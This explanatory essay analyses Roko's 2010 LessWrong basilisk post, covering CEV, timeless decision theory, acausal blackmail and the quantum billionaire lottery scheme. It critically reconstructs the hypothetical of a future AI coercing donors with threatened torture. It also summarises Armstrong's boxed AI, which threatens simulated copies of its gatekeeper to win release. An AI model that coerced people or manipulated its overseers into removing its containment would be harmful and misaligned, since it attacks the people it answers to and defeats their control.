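# Roko's July 2010 LessWrong post: the original basilisk argument

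## The ideas Roko's readers already shared

On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, posting as Roko, published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. One passage raised the possibility that a well-meaning future AI would punish people who had known about existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) and had given too little money to reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the site the year before, soon deleted the post. Since early 2011 people have called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary serpent that kills whoever sees it, because reading the argument was supposedly dangerous.

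The text survives only in copies. The main one is a saved version of the web page with its comments, which the Internet Archive has also captured. Screenshots of Yudkowsky's replies survive too. RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors are openly hostile to LessWrong, links to the saved page and the screenshots, and prints a long extract in its article *Roko's basilisk*. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler 2018) cites one of the screenshots for a reply dated 24 July. The image's file name wrongly gives the month as June, before the post existed.

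The extract's wording is probably accurate, since writers friendly to LessWrong quote the central sentences exactly as RationalWiki's editors do, and the two groups agree on little else. But the extract is missing some text, including the sentence in which Roko explains what the punishment would achieve. RationalWiki's paraphrases are less reliable than its quotations. Its editors write that the partners of some donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the non-profit Yudkowsky had founded and where Roko was then an intern, had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. They are describing a post Roko wrote on 22 July, which is still available in full. In it Roko mentions one unnamed person whose partner wanted less involvement in existential risk. He doesn't mention a threat to leave. He doesn't mention money either, which RationalWiki's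 editors acknowledge in a footnote.

### The altruist's burden

That earlier post, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, described the problem that the next day's post offered to solve. Roko began with markets, where people earn money by doing what others want, so even selfish people end up serving the general good. Charity doesn't reward givers in this way, and Roko thought they actually faced a penalty.

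Roko's reasoning came from public choice theory, the branch of economics that deals with political decisions. In the textbook case of a special interest, a small group with a lot at stake fights hard for its subsidy, while the millions who each lose a few cents don't bother to resist. The same logic works against a generous donor, who takes time and money from a few people who feel the loss keenly (a partner, children, friends) and spreads the benefit over billions who each gain a tiny amount. The few retaliate, while the billions don't notice. Friends might find the donor weird, and potential partners might stay away for the sake of their future children. The donor also loses status, because they have less left to show off and the most efficient charities look the strangest. Roko put the socially optimal donation at almost everything a person in the West has, but admitted that he knew of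 nobody who gave away 99.5% of their disposable income.

His evidence is thin. He cites personal experience (the unnamed colleague, worse relations with his own family, and pressure from friends) and psychology experiments. Men whom researchers had primed with romantic thoughts spent more on conspicuous luxuries but not on necessities, and were more helpful when helping let them look heroic or dominant. Women primed with such thoughts helped more in public but not in private. Roko counted each study as only a small amount of evidence, and even that may be too much, since the experiments measured what people do to impress a mate, not how families treat a donor. He relies mostly on the theory that effort spent on the many is not spent on the few, and he assumed that by default the few will give less in return.

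Another LessWrong user, Multifoliaterose, had claimed that people who research charities carefully and give away a large share of their wealth do well out of it, because they feel better about themselves. Roko replied that they could get the same feeling from a small donation made without research, because people are normally unable to feel the scale of a problem. When commenters pointed out that someone who gives 5% to a conventional charity can live very well, he agreed, and said that his claim was about the trade-off between doing well and doing good.

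The main objection in the comments was that the resentment had nothing to do with altruism. One commenter argued that people want attention from those close to them, and would resent conspicuous consumption just as much if it took the same time and money. The reply was that what is best for you would still differ from what is best for everyone, and that supporting an efficient charity also makes you look as if you have joined a cult. The same critic then told Roko to find other company, since in some internet-marketing circles it was almost gauche *not* to have a charitable project. Somebody answered that the thesis holds to the extent that people aren't free to choose their company. The objection seriously weakens the idea that people punish altruism as such, but donors would still face about the same social penalties, which were all that Roko needed for his argument the next day.

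### Friendly AI and the value of a donation

LessWrong's readers worried about AI more than any other existential risk. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values. Such an AI need not be pleasant or obedient, and an unfriendly one need not be malicious. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI trained to make people smile that ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He divides the problem into three parts: keeping the AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and specifying a goal precisely enough that pursuing it does not wipe out humanity. He thought the third part was the hard one, and coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was his answer to the second.

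Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrong and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense he wants B, and a friend who knew this and handed him A would not be helping. Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The third condition matters when people disown their own desires. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified at himself, his extrapolated volition does not include the killing.

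The extrapolated wishes of billions of people will still clash, so the AI should act only where those wishes are "coherent", meaning that many people's wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement stands against them. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm wish among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less consensus to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

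CEV was a sketch of a goal, not a design that anyone could build. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes in Fred's brain state, does "something complicated", and returns Fred's volition. He calls the complicated part "the dynamic" and does not spell it out. He describes his measures of unpredictability and self-contradiction as ad hoc. He expected the document to be out of date in about a month, then added a note that it had taken two days. But people at SIAI still discussed CEV as a live plan in 2010, according to RationalWiki's article, and part of Roko's purpose was to point out a possible flaw in it.

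The 2004 document also helps explain why SIAI's supporters believed that money could improve humanity's odds. Yudkowsky describes what amounts to a race between a team trying to build a Friendly AI and everyone else who might build a self-improving one. A team could destroy humanity by stumbling on a design that improves itself, without understanding why it works. Faster computers make that easier every year, but they don't make a Friendly AI easier to build. The careful team has to find funding and people and solve every stage of the problem before anyone else switches on a self-improving machine that isn't Friendly. SIAI had only a handful of researchers. If humanity's survival depended on so few people, paying for one more might make a meaningful difference.

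A speaker for SIAI estimated that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar. RationalWiki's editors quote the figure with scorn; Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, complained that they had taken it out of context. Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, said in 2014 that her estimate had fallen since 2009 but was still high. The figure is less outlandish than it sounds, because it requires only a small effect on humanity's chance of survival. If only the six billion people Yudkowsky mentions count, eight lives per dollar means that a dollar raises that chance by about 1.3 in a billion, and a million dollars by about 0.13 of a percentage point. If future generations count too, a far smaller effect would be enough. But the whole estimate depends on the size of this effect, which nobody had a way of measuring.

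The day before Roko wrote a post that took the value of donating to SIAI for granted, LessWrong readers were disputing that value in the comments on his first post. One commenter asked whether anybody had found a method of turning money into Friendly AI, and wondered what physics would have gained if Einstein had left the patent office to run a Relativity Foundation that published no rigorous results for ten years. The commenter thought that the field still lacked a line of attack and that money was not what held back mathematical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky answered that he could not do justice to two jobs. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whom the critic had cited as proof that good work needed no institute, also disagreed, arguing that someone serious about building a Friendly AI would want a full-time team with secure funding and a building. Another commenter pointed out that the Future of Humanity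 Institute at Oxford (FHI), a respectable academic body, also depended mostly on donations.

### Choosing alongside a copy of yourself

CEV concerns what an AI should want. Yudkowsky also had his own theory of how an AI should choose, given what it wants. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this theory differs from the standard view. Two players each decide, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows.

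| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | you $0, other $15 |
| **You defect** | you $15, other $0 | $1 each |

Now let the other player be an exact copy of you, in an identical room, working through the same thoughts.

Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its action will cause. Your choice has no causal effect on the copy, so you treat the copy's move as fixed but unknown. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns you 10*p* dollars on average, and defecting earns 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 14*p*. Defecting earns 1 + 4*p* dollars more whatever *p* is, so you defect. Your copy reasons the same way and also defects, and you each get $1.

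Under timeless decision theory (TDT), *p* does not stay the same for both choices. You and the copy are running the same decision procedure in two places, and it cannot give two different answers. An agent should therefore choose as if it were choosing the procedure's output everywhere it runs. That leaves two possible outcomes, $10 each or $1 each, so the agent cooperates. No signal passes between the rooms, and your cooperation does not cause the copy's.

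Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two players' moves don't always match. Suppose the other player makes the same move as you with probability *q*, whichever move you make. Cooperating is then worth 10*q* and defecting 15 − 14*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 0.625. TDT does not recommend cooperating with everybody. Against someone who will defect regardless, a TDT agent also defects, because it gets $1 instead of $0.

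The theory also covers prediction, which Roko's argument requires. Someone who predicts you accurately enough by working through your reasoning is in effect running your decision procedure too. Yudkowsky held that you should choose as if your choice determined the prediction, even if it was made years ago. But he had not finished the theory. His long paper on TDT put off the formal statement of the algorithm, and it was much less clear how the theory applied to two different agents reasoning about each other than to two copies, because the result for different agents depends on both agents' procedures.

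### From trade to blackmail

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of the other. Suppose each of two such agents can easily make something the other values, and each can work out that the other will do so only for a partner who does the same. If both are right, both produce the goods and each gets what it wanted. This requires a lot of knowledge, because each agent has to know what the other wants and how it decides, and has to be sure that the other won't take the benefit without giving anything in return.

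The core of the idea is older than LessWrong. Oesterheld, who has worked out what it would mean to cooperate in this way with civilisations elsewhere in a multiverse, takes the idea from Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the view that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate. The idea of bargaining with a future AI this way goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson raised it on the SL4 message board. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives this as the earliest mention its author knew of.

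Acausal blackmail replaces the favour with a threat. The victim complies because they predict a punishment, though nobody has sent them a message. Stuart Armstrong had published two LessWrong posts on related themes in the months before Roko's. In "The AI in a box boxes you", of 2 February 2010, an AI confined to a computer threatens its human gatekeeper. It says it will run many copies of him, each in what seems to be his present situation, and torture every copy that refuses to let it out. The gatekeeper can't tell whether he is the original or a copy, so he has a selfish reason to open the box. An AI with only a text terminal probably couldn't learn enough about him to make the copies. Roko did not use the argument that you may yourself be the simulation, as RationalWiki's article notes.

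Armstrong's second post, "The Blackmail Equation" of 10 March, is closer to what Roko wrote. It set out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a decision theory workshop at SIAI. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. The scandal would ruin him too, so once she has refused, he has no reason to carry out the threat. But suppose he can precommit, meaning bind himself in advance to an act he may have no reason to perform when the time comes. If the countess knows he has done so, she pays because she predicts that he would otherwise reveal the affair, and he avoids the scandal.

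One commenter raised the obvious weak point, asking, "What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond to blackmail?" If she has, and the baron knows it, his threat gains him nothing. Another commenter suggested thinking of the players as algorithms, each responding to information about the other's algorithm rather than to the other's moves, which makes it unclear who gets to commit first. A third, who had been at the workshop, stayed out of the argument because he was "incredibly confused" by acausal trade and blackmail. He had heard that rough drafts on the subject were going around at SIAI and FHI, but hadn't managed to get them. A researcher who had been working at FHI later wrote that Roko's post was a garbled version of ideas from there.

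## The punishment argument, step by step

Roko described the threat in a single paragraph and supported it in a footnote. LessWrong's wiki includes the two sentences missing from RationalWiki's extract, which contain most of the reasoning. Roko imagines a positive singularity, in which someone has created a superintelligent AI that turns out well for humanity. This AI is a "singleton", an agent with no rival able to check it. It "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who knew about existential risk but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reduce it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make a positive singularity more likely. Roko thought that an AI acting on CEV might do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker", that is, if it took account of how people behave when they predict what it will do.

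Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI acting on CEV would want its own creation to have been as likely as possible, because its creation is so good for humanity.
2. Donations to reduce existential risk make its creation likelier.
3. Some potential donors would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for giving less.
4. An AI that decides acausally counts those extra donations as a benefit of its policy, even though the donors made them before it existed.
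5. The benefit is greater than the harm to the people it punishes.

It follows that such an AI may have precommitted to punish donors who held back. Roko nearly states the second and third premises. He implies the others, and he offers no argument that CEV would add up benefits and harms in this way. He also hedges throughout, calling the punishment an "ominous possibility" and something CEV "might" do.

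"Precommitted" is slightly misleading here, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't bind itself to anything. Armstrong's baron could tell the countess what he had done. Under TDT, the threat works without the AI having done anything in 2010, as long as it would punish people later and people in 2010 could work this out.

### When a threat would pay

Roko gives no figures for costs and benefits, so the following example is an illustration and not his. Suppose there are *N* potential donors, and the threat moves a fraction *f* of them to give more. Each donor it moves adds δ to the probability of a positive singularity, which is worth *V*. The AI punishes everyone else, at a cost of *C* per person, but only if it comes to exist, which has probability *P*. Judged before anyone has decided what to give, the policy pays if

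*N* · *f* · δ · *V* > *N* · (1 − *f*) · *P* · *C*

Suppose the threat persuades 100 of 1,000 donors to give more, and each of those 100 raises the probability of success by one in a million. If success is worth 10 billion lives, each adds an expected 10,000 lives, or 1,000,000 in total. If the probability of success is 0.1, the other 900 donors each have a one in ten chance of being punished. If each punishment is as bad as 100 deaths, the expected harm is equivalent to 9,000 deaths. The threat's expected benefit is therefore more than 100 times its expected harm.

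The result depends heavily on δ. At the SIAI speaker's rate of eight lives per dollar, an extra $1,250 from a donor would save 10,000 lives, which corresponds here to a δ of one in a million. That value is therefore consistent with what SIAI's supporters believed. But if δ were below nine in a billion, the threat would do more harm than good. The number of donors doesn't matter because *N* appears on both sides.

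The threat would still produce a small net gain if only one of the 1,000 donors responded, because the gain would be 10,000 lives and the loss 9,990.

Roko argues roughly this way in his footnote. He expects readers to doubt that anyone could take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He replies that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, was "severely worried" by the idea, "to the point of having terrible nightmares". He reasons that because the threat had worked on at least one person, it would be a tempting policy to adopt. The nightmares are the only evidence he gives for the third premise.

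The reaction of one person at SIAI is weak evidence that the threat would work. Roko doesn't say whether the person gave any more money, and the AI gains nothing from a threat that only makes someone lose sleep. Someone at SIAI was also already far more committed to the cause, and more familiar with the ideas behind the threat, than an ordinary potential donor.

Yudkowsky quoted the remark at the start of his angry reply, and some readers have since taken the words for his own. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) repeats Slate magazine's claim that Yudkowsky said Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko's footnote concerns one person, who had the nightmares before Roko posted anything. When Yudkowsky deleted the post, he separately claimed that it had caused "actual psychological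 damage to at least some readers".

### Why punish and not reward

An AI could encourage donations by promising donors a reward. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* correctly states that Roko's post "did not suggest reward", but he did consider it in a footnote. He argues there that if the world after a positive singularity is already as good as it can be, the AI can only make it better for donors by making it worse for everyone else. That would be a great loss by CEV's standards, while punishing people who gave only part of what they could might be a very small one.

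This is the least convincing step in the argument. The AI could give a few thousand donors a great deal while taking almost nothing from anyone else, just as Roko had argued the day before that a loss spread over billions of people goes unnoticed. Some rewards, such as naming a street after someone, would take almost no resources. The AI would also have fewer people to reward than to punish. In the illustration, 100 donors respond and 900 don't, so rewarding the 100 would do less harm than punishing the 900 unless each reward harmed other people more than the loss of 900 lives.

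There is a better reason for punishment that Roko doesn't give. If life after a positive singularity is wonderful for everybody, an extra reward adds little, and few people would give up their income today to get it. Many more might do so if the AI threatened to replace that wonderful life with something dreadful. But this assumes that people respond to threats from an AI that doesn't exist yet by giving money, when they might just as well turn against the people trying to build it.

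### Who is at risk

Roko isn't consistent about whom the AI would punish. He first says it would punish every potential donor who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to "x-risk motivation" (presumably he meant mitigation). He had admitted the day before that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5%, so this would cover practically everyone who had heard of the problem. A few lines later he expects "a living hell" for a significant fraction of those now working to reduce existential risk, "say, the least generous half", but doesn't explain why the other half would escape.

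People who are ignoring the problem have nothing to fear, and for them the same future is one of "fun and plenty". The AI would gain nothing by punishing them, because a threat can only affect people who think about it. Strictly speaking, someone who has heard of existential risk and dismissed it still "knew about" it, but Roko exempts these people too.

Roko writes that even if you put the chance of the punishment at only 1%, the chance that the AI would do this to a random person who dismisses existential risk as nonsense is essentially zero. The 1% is the only probability he puts a number on in the passage. He offers it for a sceptical reader and gives no estimate of his own. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* records that some months later, after leaving the site, he wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability of the harm they might do him at something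 like 1/500. He didn't show how he reached that figure.

The argument makes the altruist's burden heavier, because a person who gave half their income might end up far worse off than a neighbour who gave nothing and never thought about the matter. Some donors may have hoped that the future would make up for their sacrifices, and Roko warned that this belief in a just world could backfire.

Giving more out of fear doesn't protect the donor either. Roko writes that the AI is "even more likely to want to punish you" if you think this way, seemingly because a person who gives more in response to a threat has shown that threats work on them. The AI has more reason to make the threat when more people take it seriously. In the illustration, if the fraction of donors who respond rises from a tenth to a fifth, the gain doubles to 2,000,000 lives and the loss falls to 8,000.

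But a donor who responds by giving everything has met the demand and is safe. The people in danger belong to a group on which the threat works, but don't do enough themselves. The living hell Roko describes also depends on the AI applying one rule to the whole group. If the AI could foresee exactly who would comply, it could threaten only them and would never have to punish anybody.

This reasoning led to the idea that the argument itself was dangerous to read. According to RationalWiki, commenters complained that Roko had put them at greater risk just by telling them about it. One of them, jimrandomh, compared the post to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which an image called the Basilisk kills people who see it.

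Roko called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". It is unjust because it falls on people who did more than most to help and spares those who did nothing. A simple utilitarian would judge the policy by its total benefit, regardless of what anyone deserves. In the illustration, the AI would punish 900 people, most of whom had perhaps been quite generous, and the benefits would still far outweigh the harm.

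### What Roko concluded

Roko does not ask for money in the paragraph. He mentions that a reader could respond by giving more, and immediately explains why that makes things worse. The way out he offers donors later in the post is a scheme involving lottery tickets.

Roko drew his conclusion about AI in the comments. When someone pointed out that threats of torture would be more likely to bring a mob to SIAI's gates than to bring in donations, Roko agreed and added that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". The LessWrong wiki states his conclusion more strongly, as a demand that nobody ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values. In the comment, Roko asks only for a different goal for the AI and doesn't object to Friendly AI as such.

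Many readers have missed this because the same conditional claim can support opposite conclusions. Suppose an AI built to carry out CEV might punish people who gave too little. A frightened donor might conclude that they had better give more, whereas Roko concluded that nobody should build that AI. RationalWiki treats the argument the first way, presenting it as a reason to fund such projects and likening it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so great.

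The argument has some force as a criticism of CEV, provided CEV really would reason like this. The general complaint that a utilitarian will sacrifice a few people for the sake of many is much older and requires no decision theory. Roko adds that the victims would be the project's own supporters, and that the AI would harm them for choices they made before it existed. That is a good reason for a donor not to want such an AI, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false, because a correct moral theory can still imply that something terrible should happen to you.

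By Roko's own reasoning, publishing the argument put his readers in danger, and Yudkowsky later gave this as his reason for being so angry. Roko could have answered that if his warning kept people from building such an AI, it would not exist to punish anyone.

### Alice, Bob and the other later versions

The LessWrong wiki gives a more technical version of the argument, in which Alice lives before Bob. Bob is an algorithm that does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows his source code exactly, so his threat can influence her before he exists. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would see no point in punishing a choice Alice had already made. She would see this in his code and keep her money. If he follows TDT, he can recognise that Alice, by modelling him accurately, has a copy of his reasoning in her head, so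 their decisions are connected.

This is the wiki editors' reconstruction, though they introduce it as something that "Roko observed". Roko's paragraph doesn't mention Alice, Bob or source code. The Alice and Bob wording appears in the revision history of the wiki's page, *Roko's basilisk*, which went up in October 2015, more than five years after the post. The editors also say that the AI would single out people who had thought about the argument because those people had a better chance of simulating its code. The only reason Roko gives in the paragraph is that such people respond to the threat.

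The reconstruction usefully spells out how a later agent could influence an earlier one, which Roko left to his readers. But it leaves out his AI's reason for making the threat. In the reconstruction, Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and Bob wants her money. Roko's AI wants people to have made its existence more likely, which is possible only if its existence is uncertain. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* makes a similar change when it describes the superintelligence as "hypothetical, but inevitable". If the AI were inevitable, no donation could make it more likely, and it would gain nothing by punishing people who didn't give.

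Other retellings change what people have to do to be safe. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Roko's words accurately, then extends the threat to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to do what they could to create it. Roko's donors were supposed to fund work to reduce existential risk, which is a broader cause than building one machine. In both wikis, the AI also wants to exist as soon as possible, and RationalWiki's editors explain that more than 150,000 people die every day without it. Roko writes only about raising the chances of a good outcome. The two aims can conflict, because a team that hurries is more likely to build an unfriendly AI by mistake.

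Later retellings have also made the AI itself nastier. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, helping to create the AI guarantees humanity's obsolescence, while refusing means that it "might punish us for eternity". Roko's AI is supposed to be good, and most people would flourish under it. Some later versions change this deliberately. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* correctly describes the original AI as roughly aligned with human values, then explains that people have since dropped CEV and given the AI a simple drive that depends on its own existence. An AI like that needs no moral justification for torturing anyone, so an objection to CEV's morals doesn't apply, but this version of the argument is also no longer a criticism of CEV.

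The simulations are another addition to Roko's paragraph, which is about current donors living through a hell after the singularity and doesn't mention copies. An AI would need to recreate people only if they had died before it arrived. In a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, reproduced by West Coast Stat Views, the AI threatens to duplicate your mind exactly and make the duplicate suffer for "billions of subjective years". The blogger replies that a character in a computer simulation isn't you just because it has your name. RationalWiki's editors likewise argue that the threat is meaningless to anyone who doesn't regard a copy as themselves.

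Making the torture last so long also undermines the utilitarian case for it. In the illustration, the policy does more harm than good once each punishment is as bad as about 11,000 deaths. A billion years of torture is as long as 12.5 million lives of 80 years. If each of those counts as one life lost, the AI would have to get more than 99% of potential donors to give for the threat to be worth making.

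## The quantum billionaire trick: Roko's proposed way out

Roko's argument seems to leave donors with a choice between trouble at home and punishment by a good AI. Roko meant the "quantum billionaire trick" of his title to solve both problems. Its cheapest form is buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give away the winnings. Most retellings leave out the trick, although it was the post's actual proposal.

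### Branches and their weight

The trick depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 and Bryce DeWitt later popularised. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that, on this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of a constantly splitting multiverse. On the usual view, only one outcome occurs, and chance decides which. Under many-worlds, the result still looks random to someone inside a branch. Physicists still disagree about the interpretation, but Yudkowsky had told LessWrong's readers that it was obviously true, and Roko took it for granted.

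Roko had explained how he understood the many-worlds interpretation in an earlier post, *MWI, copies and probability*. He wrote that you are "not a line through time, but a branching tree". You don't notice the branching because you only remember the past, and only one path leads from the end of any twig back to the trunk. He guessed that the world copies itself about 10⁴⁰ times a second, give or take twenty orders of magnitude, and invited physicists to correct him. He suspected that after a day almost all of your copies would still be following the same schedule. After some decades they would have different jobs and probably different partners.

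Each branch also has a weight, or measure, given by the squared size of its quantum amplitude. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. A probability of *p* for a quantum event therefore means that a proportion *p* of your future copies, counted by weight, will experience it. If you enter a quantum lottery with odds of one in 100 million, some copy of you is certain to win, but the winning copies have only one hundred-millionth of the total weight.

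This is true only of quantum chance. Roko contrasts it with a distant digit of pi, which looks random to anyone who hasn't calculated it but is the same on every branch. If a lottery's result were fixed in this way when you bought your ticket, you might lose on every branch. The bouncing balls probably magnify tiny quantum differences enough to prevent that. A gambler could also choose the numbers with a quantum random number generator, so that a copy of the gambler on some branch would pick the winning ones whatever they were.

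### How the trick was meant to work

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* summarises the scheme but doesn't quote it, so the purpose of some steps has to be partly inferred. You first gamble on a quantum event at very long odds, so that on some branch you become extremely rich. Before you know the result, you commit to donating all the winnings to AI research, which makes a positive singularity more likely on the winning branch. The scheme also involves acausal trade with unfriendly AIs on other branches. Presumably the good AI on the winning branch would offer those AIs something they want in return for better treatment of the people on their branches. The trade would have to be acausal because no message can pass between branches.

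A commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing all this, and he answered "sure". He could easily have been buying tickets, but the plan left the trading to an AI that nobody had built, and a one-word reply doesn't show how seriously he meant the rest.

The trick might relieve the altruist's burden, the personal sacrifice of giving heavily. On nearly every branch the donor loses only the price of a ticket, and no partner is likely to leave over that. But by the reasoning of *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, the people close to the winning copy would surely resent losing a jackpot more than a monthly donation. A billionaire who kept 1% would still have £10 million to live on, but RationalWiki's editors describe a commitment to donate everything.

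Roko also writes that the precommitment would count as fulfilling the donor's side of the acausal bargain, so a donor could escape punishment for the price of a lottery ticket. The idea seems to be that an AI that decides acausally would judge donors by the policy they adopted. The copies of the donor that lose adopted the same policy as the copy that wins, and would have handed over the jackpot if they had won it.

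But the AI has no obvious reason to accept this, because it demands 100% of a donor's disposable income. Suppose that income is £10,000 and the donor buys one £1 ticket, which returns 50p on average. If the AI spared such donors, it would receive on average one twenty-thousandth of what it demanded. Spending the whole £10,000 on tickets would come closer to meeting the demand, but the donor would then have no disposable income left on almost any branch, and would bear the full altruist's burden again. A small gamble would therefore satisfy the AI only if the ticket were worth far more to it than the average return.

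Trading with unfriendly AIs doesn't remove the threat either, because in Roko's argument the good AI punishes people. The trade might save people on branches where an unfriendly AI would otherwise kill them, but a losing copy on a branch where a good AI arises anyway would still have to hope that this AI accepted the ticket.

### Why care about a copy who wins?

A donor who loses has to believe that it matters what a copy does on a branch they will never see. But Roko had polled LessWrong readers on the value of extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with, and the overwhelming opinion was that such copies had little value. One respondent, Sly, put the value at zero and asked why it should matter that the copy was of him.

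Roko replied in *MWI, copies and probability* with a thought experiment. You throw a grenade with a quantum detonator at Sly. On half the branches by weight it vaporises him instantly, and on the other half it disarms itself and dispenses $100. The Sly who survives has $100 and has lost only a copy that he claims not to value. Roko asked whether Sly should charge you with attempted murder, or thank you and ask for another grenade. If Sly is grateful for the first grenade but doesn't want another, he will still be grateful each time you ignore his wishes and throw one, which Roko thought inconsistent. Roko concluded that physics gives us a very strong reason to care about our copies.

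Several commenters thought he had shown only that people don't want to die. One pointed out that Sly would object just as much to a grenade controlled by an ordinary coin toss, where there might be no copies at all. If physicists found tomorrow that the other branches don't exist, people would still care about much the same things. Someone replied that if many worlds is true, wanting a high chance of surviving a quantum event is the same as valuing your future copies.

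Wei Dai identified three intuitions that can't all be right: that we value copies on other quantum branches, that we don't value copies who are merely far away in space, and that we ought to value both kinds equally. He thought Roko was giving up the second. Roko suggested another way out, in which people expect to become their copies on other branches rather than valuing them for their own sake.

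That suggestion matters for the lottery because before the draw you can look forward to becoming the winner, as any gambler can, but afterwards the losing copies know that they haven't won and never will. One commenter drew this distinction between caring about your possible future selves and caring, after the split, about a counterpart on another branch. The grenade is good evidence that people care about their possible future selves, but poor evidence that they care about counterparts on other branches.

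A few commenters were willing to accept the grenade, a position known as quantum suicide. One would take the $100 if the device were perfectly reliable, nobody would grieve for him and his death did no harm to anyone else. The idea already had a lottery version, which *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), a popular book on many worlds, retells as a classic. Its "infallible way" for a believer to get very rich is to buy one ticket and wire himself up to a machine that kills him if he loses, so that every surviving copy is a winner. In Roko's scheme the losers stay alive, so he has to count them when he adds up the results.

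A reader who finds the grenade example persuasive doesn't yet have a reason to buy a ticket. Sly has good reason to worry about the branch where the grenade explodes, because it has half the total weight. If he cares about branches in proportion to their weight, he should care 50 million times less about a branch with a hundred-millionth of the total.

### What a £1 ticket buys

Suppose a ticket costs £1 and gives you a one in 100 million chance of winning £50 million. Weighted by measure, the return is

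(1 / 100,000,000) × £50,000,000 = £0.50

If you donate the £1 instead, the charity gets the full £1 on every branch. The ticket therefore does half as much good as donating, if each pound does the same amount of good and value adds up across branches in proportion to their weight.

At the SIAI speaker's rate of about 1.3 in a billion per dollar, a £50 million win would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 6.7 percentage points (treating pounds as dollars). This large gain would occur only on the winning branches, so the average gain over all branches is about 0.67 in a billion. Even on the winning branches, the money would most likely not change whether humanity survived.

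The ticket does so badly because the lottery keeps half the money. In a fair bet the prize would be £100 million, and the gambler would do exactly as much good as the donor. RationalWiki refers to a "quantum investment strategy", and some investments might offer better odds than a lottery. At fair odds, someone who staked £10,000 would have a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a billionaire, but would still do no more good than by donating the money directly.

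Many worlds makes no difference to this calculation. Someone who thinks there is only one world also gets 50p by multiplying the prize by the probability of winning it. Being guaranteed to win in some worlds gives you no overall advantage, because you are also guaranteed to lose in almost all the others.

### When the gamble might still make sense

A large gift might do more good per pound than a small one. If a research project needs £50 million to start, the full sum may achieve a great deal even though a single pound would achieve nothing. Buying the ticket in the example is better than donating if each pound of the jackpot does more than twice as much good as a pound given alone. This is a reasonable argument for gambling, and it would also apply if there were only one world. But small donors can also reach £50 million by pooling their money. And with so few researchers to pay, SIAI might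 well have done less good with its fiftieth million than with its first.

A donor might also care especially that *at least one* branch turns out well. *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines*, a later LessWrong note, suggests that if a second utopia adds less value than the first, it might be better to let a quantum random number choose which of several AI safety organisations gets your whole donation than to divide the money equally between them on every branch. Each organisation would then be fully funded on some branch, which should increase the chance that at least one branch ends up with a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

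Suppose one of two plans for building AI would save humanity and the other would destroy it, but nobody knows which is which. If people pick a plan by argument and follow it on every branch, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving on all of them and otherwise dies on all of them. If they let a quantum coin decide, humanity is certain to survive on half the branches by weight. The average chance of survival is 50% either way, but the coin removes the risk of losing every branch.

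One commenter agreed that the note was factually right but didn't think the result was an improvement. Another pointed out that the plan works only if you can carry it out whichever number comes up. If you give up whenever you dislike the result, your copies aren't dividing the options between them. In Roko's version, only the winner has anything left to do, and the winner might back out. You could prevent this by signing the ticket over to the charity before the draw, but then you would only have given the charity something worth about 50p.

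Caring that at least one branch turns out well has a more serious problem. If Roko was even roughly right about how often the world splits, there are so many branches that some will almost certainly turn out well whatever anyone does, so one person's lottery ticket is very unlikely to make the difference between one good branch and none. Someone who gives special importance to a good future existing at all should perhaps do the same for a terrible one, and with so many branches, both are close to certain.

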